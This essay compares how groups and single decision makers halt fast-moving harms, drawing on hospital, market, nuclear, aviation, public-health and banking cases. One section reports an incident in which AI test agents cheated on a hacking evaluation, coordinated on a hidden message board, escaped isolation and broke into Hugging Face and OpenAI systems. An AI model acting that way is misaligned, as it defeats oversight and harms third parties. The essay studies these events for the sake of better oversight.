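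The group's better judgement may still be worth the delay. Suppose that anyone who misjudges the agent leaves it running until the next shift, eight hours later, and it deletes another 1,440 accounts in that time. At the error rates from the urn experiment, the group would lose 72 fewer accounts on average, before counting its delay. Each minute of discussion loses three more accounts when the group decides correctly, so the group does better overall if it takes less than about 27 minutes. A committee that needs four hours to convene would take far too long.

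The results on leadership differ for a related reason. In the simulated economy, the group controlled one variable and everyone saw the same screen, so the leader had little to organise. In a cardiac arrest, several people have to do different things at the same moment. Also, unlike the Basel students, the Berkeley leaders were given the position without learning how to lead. *Importance of leadership in cardiac arrest situations* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2013) concludes that firm direction suits a known procedure, but that a less directive leader may be better when people still have to work out what is wrong.

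Improvised groups aren't always slow. Most of Blinder and Morgan's students had never met, and they did well because they didn't have to divide the work under time pressure. When a group does have to, practicing together probably helps. In *Improve Cardiac Emergency Preparedness by Building a Team-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Educational Plan*, the average teamwork rating of 43 student teams rose from 6.7 to 9.0 after team training. A higher teamwork rating doesn't show that a team is faster, however.

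### What an AI emergency resembles

Deciding whether to release a model is like the decisions of a central bank or of Eisenhardt's firms, because evidence arrives over weeks and nobody has to act within minutes.

An agent that is deleting accounts is closer to a cardiac arrest, except that one person can press a stop button, while resuscitation needs several people. The retailer would then need a team to cancel passwords, restore accounts and answer customers at the same time. That work would go faster if people had agreed beforehand who does what.

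Overseers may not know at first that they have an emergency, which makes them more like doctors making a diagnosis. In another Basel study, which Hunziker and colleagues describe, 20 teams of three physicians treated a simulated patient who had a severe allergic reaction but whose complaints suggested a collapsed lung. Only six teams found the right diagnosis without help, compared with 17 of 20 when the misleading complaints were absent. Teams that thought aloud and connected different findings did better. These results are another reason for unsure overseers to pause the agent before they discuss it, if a pause is safe.

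People who join a discussion late may also hear wrong information. In 20 simulated cardiac arrests, 18% of the 201 pieces of information passed to arriving colleagues were inaccurate. Most of the errors were in numbers that kept changing, such as doses given so far. An overseer who joins a call halfway through should read the count of deleted accounts from the screen rather than rely on a colleague's memory.

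### A drill that would test it

No experiment described here compared one person with a group while the harm continued. A company could do so by adapting the randomised drills for testing vetoes, using a simulated agent that damages a copy of the database in real time. The drills would compare a lone operator, three people who had practised together, and three who had never worked together, each with the power to stop the agent. The Basel physicians were only a room away, but a real overseer may be asleep, so the drills would start at unannounced hours, with people wherever they happened to be.

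Some drills should have an obvious fault with a written procedure, and others a puzzling fault, where the log points to the wrong cause. The company should record how many minutes passed and how many log entries people saw before they acted, because a group might need no more evidence than one person but still take long enough to lose twice as many accounts.

It should take these figures from the system's own records. The physicians in the 2009 trial gave their teams a median rating of seven out of ten, and these ratings were unrelated to how well the teams had done. Hardly any of the physicians remembered the delays.

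If response times vary as much as the times to the first shock did in Basel, about 26 drills for each arrangement would be enough to detect a 40-second difference nine times in ten. Companies will probably need more, because where people happen to be will add variation. They could also give half of the unpractised groups the ten-minute leadership lesson some months before the drills, to find out whether it works for people who oversee software.

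## Events too fast for any meeting: markets and AI agents

The hospital teams lost time getting organised, but they knew that the patient's heart had stopped. Outside the laboratory, overseers may have no time to gather, or they may have days but not know that anything is wrong. These problems arose in a 2010 crash of American share prices, a 2012 software fault at the stockbroker Knight Capital, and a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on another company, Hugging Face.

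### Five seconds in Chicago

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller could have managed the trade personally or handed it to a broker, but used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders panicked and volume rose, the program sold faster.

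Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). From 2:41 to 2:45:27 p.m., the E-mini futures contract lost more than 5%, about a third of that in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling eased and some buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

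Detecting the problem took up nearly all of the response time, because a trigger that depends on price can't fire until the price has moved. Once it fired, nobody had to be informed or make a decision, because the exchange had already chosen the trigger and the length of the pause. An official acting alone, five minutes from the switch, would have reached it after the price had hit its lowest point, and a committee would not yet have started its discussion.

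Slides that the SEC (2010) presented later that month also show the rebound starting at the pause. The timing is persuasive evidence that the pause caused the rebound, but this is one event, and buyers might have returned anyway. People reacted more slowly than the exchange's computers. The fund's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

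The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling. The regulators' staff found that the sudden price falls had set off trading firms' own automatic pauses. Each firm's staff then had to judge whether it was safe to go on, and some firms stayed out of the market. With so few buyers left, a few shares sold for a penny. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they made the crash worse. The exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped everyone, including the sellers, for the same five seconds.

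This complicates the case for letting any one overseer stop a system, because other people relied on these firms to keep buying shares. In June 2010, the SEC approved a coordinated pause for individual shares. Every exchange must stop trading a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

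It is also hard to decide in advance how long a pause should last. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought five seconds had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a major piece of news. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The regulator thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. A preset halt can therefore hasten the event it is meant to prevent, at least when the people involved can see it coming.

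### Ninety-seven e-mails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this program lost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation. The SEC thinks a simple double-check could have prevented the event, so this was a case for involving more people before the system ran.

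Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails named the affected program and the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them. Diffusion of responsibility could explain why none of the many recipients acted, but the SEC doesn't find that anyone left the e-mails for a colleague to deal with. People also ignore routine messages sent only to them, so it's unclear from this case how much of the inaction was due to the group and how much to a badly designed warning.

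When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without checking whether it had already filled the customers' orders behind them. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion it didn't own.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened. They were watching a screen that didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the program sending the orders. The technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too.

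Noticing the problem took about an hour and a half from the first e-mail, longer than any other step, but if we count only from the first bad trade, deciding what to do took longest. The SEC doesn't divide up the 45 minutes, but its account suggests that Knight spent most of them diagnosing the fault. Knight's technicians didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect the system from the market, but the firm had no procedures for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

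If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by roughly $10 million a minute, and one person with permission to disconnect the program could have limited it to about $51 million by acting five minutes after the open. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have tripped within a second. That limit may have been too tight for an account that normally held stray positions for a while, but even a limit a hundred times as high would have tripped after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million. The early losses were probably smaller than these averages imply, because the attempted repair made things worse later.

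Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this program. In October 2011, one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that fault without reviewing its controls as a whole. The following March, the chief executive signed the yearly certificate on risk controls that the rules required, after eight senior employees had signed certificates of their own. The certificate should have stated that Knight's controls complied with the rules, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The chief executive didn't notice the error, and the employees' certificates contained a similar one, so their signatures, like the nurses' second signatures, didn't provide an effective check.

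Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, so this account is the regulator's (SEC, 2013).

### Eight days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents on isolated computers that were supposed to have no direct internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives a timeline of the incident in Universal Time.

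| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, one team saw disallowed internet access and messages between agents |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened an incident, rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses |
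| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11 July | Ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nothing yet |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 23 July | | Reported that all work using that family of models had shut down |
| 29 July | | Found one more version of the model and shut it down |

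The alert came seven days and 20 hours after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered it, and investigators connected it with Hugging Face only the next day. Informing people and deciding what to do took five and a half hours in total. Even in that comparatively short time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Acting took the longest, about ten days from the first stopped test to the last version of the model, because OpenAI had to find every copy that was in use.

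The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time of the alert, and OpenAI's overseers don't seem to have ended it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' records. They found that many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, but couldn't tell why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face then cut off access on 13 July.

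But counting from late May, when one team saw the disallowed access, informing took much longer than any other step. The same team saw the agents' message activity, and the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June also linked it to a message board that the agents had improvised. OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and the meaning of the messages were not apparent to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI doesn't say whether those leaders knew about the earlier internet access.

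The leaders therefore repaired the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight, the agents were back on the internet. A restart is the decision that supporters of asymmetric rules worry about most, and OpenAI's leaders made it without knowing something their own staff already knew. Requiring three votes out of five wouldn't have helped unless one of the voters had heard about the message board. Each group at OpenAI had part of the evidence, like the overseers in the hidden-profile example.

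The decision of 27 June complicates the case for trusting an empowered individual. The on-call staff read the alert and traced it to the right test, but they quickly reached the wrong conclusion, and the test continued. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were involved or whether they could have halted the test themselves. Their judgement is also easier to criticise in hindsight, since a test of hacking ability naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. An earlier stop might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet little more than two days later.

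### More messages than anyone could read

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board from 8 to 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within hours of the first message. The agents developed conventions for managing shared equipment, including the words "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP", but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

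One person spending ten seconds on each message would need 194 hours, or about 24 working days, to read the board. Five overseers could divide the work and finish in five days, about as long as the agents took to write the messages. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to read the material with AI, and they describe their own AI assistants as often unreliable. Adding overseers can't replace automatic monitoring for this kind of event.

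METR didn't assess OpenAI's own response, so the dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report. The investigators admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

Hugging Face responded sooner with much less information about the attackers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that AI software that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. About 58 hours passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's data and the last action the company recovered.

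Its staff also ran into an unplanned veto when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters, which can't distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days, and it recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it.

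On 17 July, a day after this disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They worked it out on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials each had found.

### Would a faster vote have helped?

No official account of these cases mentions a vote that delayed a stop. The table gives estimates, based on the figures above, of what would have changed under three arrangements.

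| Event | Informing and deciding take no time | One person knows at once and acts in five minutes | A preset limit halts the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the E-mini, from 2:41 p.m. | Saves nothing | Too late for the lowest price | The fall ended after the pause |
| Knight Capital, from 9:30 a.m. | Saves most of the 45 minutes | Loss of about $51 million | Loss of about $14 million |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Saves 5.5 of about 193 hours | Ends the attack almost at once | Depends on what sets it off |

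These cases are evidence against the claim that committees are the main source of delay. At Knight, the decision was slow because staff had no rule for disconnecting the system and spent their time looking for the fault. At OpenAI, the delay before the alert was more than 30 times as long as the delay after it.

However, these cases can't show that committees are harmless, because none of the firms is known to have needed a committee's approval to intervene. Waiting four hours for a committee to convene would have added about 2% to OpenAI's response time. It would have made Knight's more than six times as long, and Knight would probably have run out of money before the members met. The harm done by waiting for a committee depends on how quickly the damage builds up and how long the firm took to notice the problem.

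One person would have been too slow to help in the futures market. At Knight, one person could have prevented most of the loss. The Hugging Face attack unfolded over days, long enough for even the four-hour committee to meet 14 times. People failed to stop it in time only because nobody who could do so knew about it. Hugging Face's investigation later counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, as skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of about 163 an hour, slightly slower than the retailer's agent.

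An automatic halt can speed up both noticing a problem and deciding to stop, but only if someone has chosen a useful trigger. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face, and an automatic halt would have stopped the tests then. OpenAI would have lost a few hours of testing, a small loss compared with closing a shop or a stock exchange. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert. People would still have had to decide when to restart the tests, and the events of 7 July show how that decision can go wrong.

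Official investigations also cover an unusual set of events because they start after something has gone badly. They include the stops that came too late and leave out both the stops that worked and the many false alarms that a more sensitive trigger would have produced. Knight's 97 unread e-mails look like an obvious warning in hindsight. To judge a warning system, a company would need to count the similar messages its staff received on ordinary mornings.

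### Companies' estimates of their own speed

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in computer auditing, security and risk, asked more than 3,400 respondents how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

It also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The most common answer was the board or senior executives, at 28%, while 18% named the head of technology, 13% named the head of information security and 20% didn't know. The same share didn't know how people in their organisation oversee AI decisions. Only 36% said that people approve most of an AI system's actions before it carries them out.

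These figures suggest that many organisations haven't told their own specialists who is allowed to stop an AI system or how to do it. But a respondent who doesn't know may have a colleague who does, and several respondents may work for the same employer, so the 56% isn't a share of organisations. ISACA also benefits if readers find the results alarming, because it sells courses and qualifications in managing AI risk, which it advertises in the same announcement.

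Confident answers are no more reliable. The 32% were estimating, and the Basel physicians hardly remembered their own delays even minutes after a simulated emergency. The question also counts time only from when people know about the incident, which leaves out the time it takes to find out, almost eight days in OpenAI's case. An hour is also a generous standard, since Knight Capital stopped its program in 45 minutes.

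## Emergencies run by committees and by one person

Unlike the firms in those cases, public officials often need a committee's approval before acting. After a disaster, governments sometimes publish an almost minute-by-minute account of who asked for what and who answered. Some of these accounts show committees failing, while others show committees doing well or a single official making the mistake.

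### Five commissioners and a governor

In 1979, five commissioners ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants. On 28 March, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the fuel melted. The commissioners worked near Washington and had poor telephone links to the plant. Their agency took about two days to grasp how serious the accident was.

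On the morning of Friday 30 March 1979, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour above the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. NRC staff had just calculated that a bad leak might produce the same figure on the ground nearby, and they assumed this had happened. One of them phoned Pennsylvania's emergency agency and recommended an evacuation. The crew had taken the reading directly above a vent during a planned release, and radiation outside the plant was low. The state's own radiation bureau told Governor Richard Thornburgh that nobody needed to leave.

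Thornburgh called Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, who had spent the morning with his colleagues trying to work out what was going on. In the transcript of their discussion, Hendrie compares himself and the governor to blind men staggering around making decisions. He withdrew the advice to evacuate everyone but thought pregnant women and young children should leave. At about 12:30 p.m., Thornburgh advised both groups to leave the area within five miles of the plant.

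Thornburgh's check with Hendrie was worth the delay, because it prevented a mass evacuation based on one misread number. But the commissioners had no procedure for examining their staff's recommendations and settling on one, and they became absorbed in the details of evacuation plans and the wording of a press release.

Over the weekend, the commissioners nearly made another mistake. Some staff feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor would soon contain enough oxygen to explode. An employee of the reactor's manufacturer and several NRC experts had correctly advised that it wouldn't, but the commissioners began to prepare new evacuation advice anyway. They stopped on Sunday, after national laboratories and two other manufacturers had reached the same conclusion.

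Communication during the Three Mile Island accident improved once Harold Denton, a senior Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, reached the plant and became the only person reporting on its condition to the commissioners, the governor and the White House. The same people still made the decisions, but they now all had the same information.

### What the chairman could do alone

President Carter had asked the mathematician John Kemeny to lead the investigation. The Kemeny Commission proposed a single administrator who would answer to the president and whom the president could dismiss. But a new committee of up to 15 members would monitor the agency, and an existing panel of reactor experts would gain the right to raise any safety issue and get a formal answer.

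The Kemeny Commission had also found divided responsibility at the plant. The company that ran it was legally responsible for training the operators but paid the reactor's manufacturer to do part of it. The manufacturer's instructors didn't know the plant's exact operating procedures, and nobody had prepared the operators for the combination of faults they met on 28 March. The commission wanted one accountable organisation to manage each plant, including during an accident.

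Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. Under his 1980 reorganisation plan, the chairman alone acts for the commission in an emergency at a plant the NRC regulates. The chairman can declare the emergency, issue orders and advise the public, but must keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow and give them a full report afterwards. In normal times, the five still decide policy by majority vote.

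In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and Chairman Gregory Jaczko took charge of the NRC's response. On 16 March, the agency advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although Japan had evacuated people only within about 12 miles. Jaczko's critics argued that the 1980 plan covered only facilities that the NRC regulates, and that no American plant was in danger. They also complained that he never formally declared he was using emergency powers, which left his colleagues unsure which rules applied. Jaczko maintained that he had acted within the law.

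The plan didn't specify how a chairman should announce that an emergency had begun and, unlike Ackerman's proposal, it set no date on which the powers would lapse. In October 2011, the other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House that Jaczko bullied staff and withheld information. He denied it, and a supporter in Congress accused the four of trying to delay safety reforms after Fukushima. Jaczko resigned in 2012. A 2014 spending law required any chairman to notify the other commissioners and Congress within a day of starting to use the emergency powers.

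The reform also couldn't guarantee that the chairman would know what was happening. On 16 March, Jaczko told Congress that a pool of used fuel at Fukushima had lost all its water, which turned out to be wrong. The five commissioners had also relied on poor information about a distant plant when they misjudged the hydrogen bubble.

### One order and one request on 11 September 2001

*We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, acted both very quickly and very slowly on the morning of 11 September 2001.

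By 9:25 a.m., two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center and a third was missing. A manager at the FAA's command centre in Virginia asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop all take-offs nationwide. While executives discussed the question, the command centre gave the order itself. At 9:42, it learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. The command centre's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

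Asking for military help took many more steps. A controller who suspected a hijacking had to tell a supervisor, and the news then passed up to headquarters. A coordinator there would call the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, which would ask the office of the Secretary of Defense. If that office approved, the order would go down the military chain of command.

FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that hijackers had probably taken a fourth plane, United 93. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby military base. The command centre replied that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49, the command centre told headquarters that somebody would have to decide within about ten minutes whether to send fighters, and a headquarters employee answered that "everybody just left the room". United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania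 at 10:03. Headquarters never requested fighters, and the air defenders first heard of the hijacking at 10:07.

During the first hijacking, controllers in Boston had skipped the protocol and phoned the air defenders directly, reaching them just before 8:38. A general told the local commander to launch two fighters and get authority later. The order to take off came at 8:46, which was still too late, because the plane hit the North Tower within a minute.

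Skipping approvals saved time but did not correct false information. At 9:21, the FAA told the air defenders that the first hijacked plane, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still flying towards Washington. The defenders ordered more fighters up to meet it within two minutes, but misunderstandings about the flight plan sent those fighters east over the ocean. A quicker request about United 93 might not have been enough either, because at 10:10 the pilots over Washington still had no permission to shoot.

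Some of the delay came from people meeting separately. At about 8:55, a manager in New York tried to tell regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably the first, and refused to be disturbed. Later, the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call. The 9/11 Commission found that, at least until 10:00, none of the three included the right officials from both the FAA and the Defense Department. Pentagon operators had faulty equipment and trouble finding secure phone numbers for the FAA. The FAA representative who finally joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

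The passengers on United 93 also had to decide as a group. They learned by phone about the attacks on the World Trade Center, and according to one call they voted on whether to attack the hijackers. They attacked at 9:57, less than half an hour after the hijacking began, and forced the hijackers to crash the plane about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. They were together in one cabin, they knew what the hijackers probably intended, and they needed nobody's permission.

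### Officers who held seven conference calls a day

Twenty-two years earlier, on 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, had mistakenly fed exercise data into its live warning system. Officers at the command posts opened a similar conference call and contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. The stations had detected nothing, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false.

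In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused two more false alarms. It corrupted test messages so that they showed hundreds of missiles instead of zero. Bomber crews started their engines, but the officers again checked the stations and called off the alert.

These calls were routine. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms and reported that in the 18 months from January 1979, officers held 3,703 routine missile conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to assess a possible threat. Only four events led to a more serious conference that brought in senior commanders, and none led to the final kind, which would have included the president. The participants knew one another's jobs, had permanent phone lines, and had a set way of asking the staff at each post how confident they were.

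They could also compare independent evidence from the satellites and the radars, which were unlikely to give the same false alarm at the same moment. An officer who relies on a single screen that combines the two loses this protection when the screen is faulty, as it was in all three alarms.

While the officers talked, others took precautions that were easy to undo. In 1979, fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. One person could order such steps at once, though only the president could order a nuclear strike. The officers therefore didn't have to choose between doing nothing and doing something irreversible.

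A chain of individual phone calls came much closer to disaster. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, writes in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. Gates dates this to November 1979, though the hour fits June 1980 better. Brzezinski knew only what his assistant told him and had no way to check it.

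These cases show little about how such a conference would have handled a real attack, because there has never been one. A system that dismissed every warning would have had the same record in 1979 and 1980. A lone officer can also get it right. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a satellite report of American missiles was false.

### A committee that can only advise

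At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", which was the WHO's highest alert at the time of the cases below. He must first consult an emergency committee of outside experts, but he doesn't have to follow its advice.

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and its members were almost evenly split. Some thought it was too early to declare an emergency, since few cases had appeared outside China, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, didn't declare one. The committee met again on 30 January, when nearly all members were in favour, and he declared an emergency that day. In that week, the number of confirmed cases rose from 581 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people.

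The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, thought in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting. But it criticised governments for doing too little in February, after the declaration, so the week's delay may not have mattered much. Tedros could have declared an emergency without the committee's agreement on 23 January but chose to wait.

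Tedros chose differently when mpox, then called monkeypox, spread in 2022. On 23 June, the committee met for five hours and advised against declaring an emergency, with eleven members opposed to a declaration and three in favour. Tedros agreed, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). The committee met again for seven hours on 21 July and didn't reach a consensus, with nine members opposed and six in favour (WHO, 2022). Fortune (2022) reversed these last two numbers, which made it look as if Tedros had followed a majority when he declared an emergency.

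Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July. It was the WHO's first declaration without the committee's support since the system began in 2005, according to *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), a news report reposted by EATG, a European AIDS patients' organisation. The WHO said in a statement, reprinted by HSToday (2022), that he had considered the committee's views along with other factors in the regulations.

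Between the two mpox decisions, reported cases rose from about 3,000 to more than 16,000, doubling about every 12 or 13 days. At that rate, one more week of discussion would have meant about 50% more cases. In January 2020, reported COVID-19 cases had grown more than 13-fold in a week. The same delay can therefore do little harm in one epidemic and great harm in another, and a committee that meets a few weeks apart may be suitable only for slower epidemics.

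Nobody can be sure that Tedros was right in 2022 to overrule the nine members who thought a declaration unnecessary. New cases began to fall within about a month, probably because of vaccination, changes in behaviour and growing immunity, but it's unclear how much the declaration contributed. The episode does show an advantage of an advisory committee over one with a veto, because the votes put the disagreement on record without preventing a decision. Tedros had overruled his advisers publicly, so he couldn't have blamed them if the declaration had done harm.

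### Slow supervision and a fast rescue

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 involved many of the same authorities in a slow decision and a fast one.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, reported in April 2023 that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. In the second half of 2022, supervisors planned to lower its rating for managing interest-rate risk and worked on a formal agreement requiring the bank to improve. The bank failed before they finished either.

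Barr called the process "too deliberative" and too concerned with gathering more evidence and reaching consensus. He was reviewing his own institution, though he had started only the previous July, and he favoured stricter supervision. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that he had produced the review without involving the other members and had relied on a limited number of interviews. This is the usual complaint about a lone decision maker, but she didn't dispute that the supervisors had acted too late.

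On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced a large loss on its bonds. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. On Friday they asked for another $100 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning. Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 limit on government insurance, so many companies didn't know whether they could pay their staff.

By law, protecting all these deposits required the consent of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who had to consult the president. They all agreed by Sunday evening, a little over two days after the bank closed.

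They had reason to hurry, because other banks would open on Monday morning and might face runs of their own. Delay past that point would have hurt all of them, and none could gain by holding out, as the departments that quarrelled over the repair bill could. There was no such deadline in 2022, when each extra month of gathering evidence seemed harmless.

The order of events also helped. A single regulator had already closed the bank, so depositors could not withdraw money while the other regulators negotiated. This resembles the rule that lets one person stop an AI agent but requires several to restart it. The other banks were closed for the weekend, which gave the regulators more time. A quick agreement isn't necessarily a good one, though, and economists still argue about whether the rescue encouraged large depositors to be careless about where they keep their money.

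### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

A few famous cases can't show whether concentrating power usually helps in an emergency. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) compared how countries with different constitutions coped with natural disasters. Nine in ten constitutions have provisions for emergencies, and at least 137 countries used such powers between 1985 and 2016.

The study covers disasters from 1990 to 2011 that affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants, in up to 122 countries. For each constitution, the researchers calculated two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, depending on who may declare it, who must approve it, and which events justify it. The other measures what the government gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They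 then estimated an equation of this form:

ln(people killed) = α + β · ln(people affected) + γ · (the two scores) + controls + error

The controls included income, population, region, type of government and the previous year's deaths. A positive γ for a score means that, among disasters that affect the same number of people, more people die where the score is higher.

Countries whose constitutions gave governments more powers in an emergency had more deaths, which surprised the researchers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the link. The researchers suspect that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for gaining power. In support of this, they found that governments with more constitutional emergency powers violated people's physical safety more in serious disasters than in smaller ones, for example through torture or political imprisonment.

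But the link was no stronger when a government had declared an emergency, which is when the powers should have done most damage if they caused the deaths. The constitutions may instead reflect something else, such as rulers who face few checks and also neglect building codes and warning systems. Constitutions seldom change, so most of the evidence comes from comparing one country with another, and the researchers allowed for differences between regions but not for every lasting difference between countries. They checked whether disaster-prone countries had written themselves stronger powers and found no sign of it.

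Controlling for the number of people affected may also distort the result, because disaster statistics can count people who had to leave their homes as affected. A government that evacuates a coast in time will then have more people affected and fewer killed, so its success will partly look like a more severe disaster.

The score for how easily a government can declare an emergency is more relevant to the choice between a group and one person, because it depends partly on whether others must agree. That score had no clear overall link with deaths. In a further test, more people died in earthquakes and floods in countries where declaring an emergency was easy, but no such pattern appeared for droughts or epidemics. Presidential democracies, which put one person in charge of the executive, lost fewer lives than other governments after accounting for the severity of disasters, though a president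 still has to share power with a legislature and courts.

The study therefore provides some evidence against giving an emergency leader very broad powers, but much less evidence that the leader should have to ask others before acting. In an earlier article, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency after a large natural disaster when the constitution gave the legislature more powers. We would expect the opposite if legislatures mainly obstructed action.

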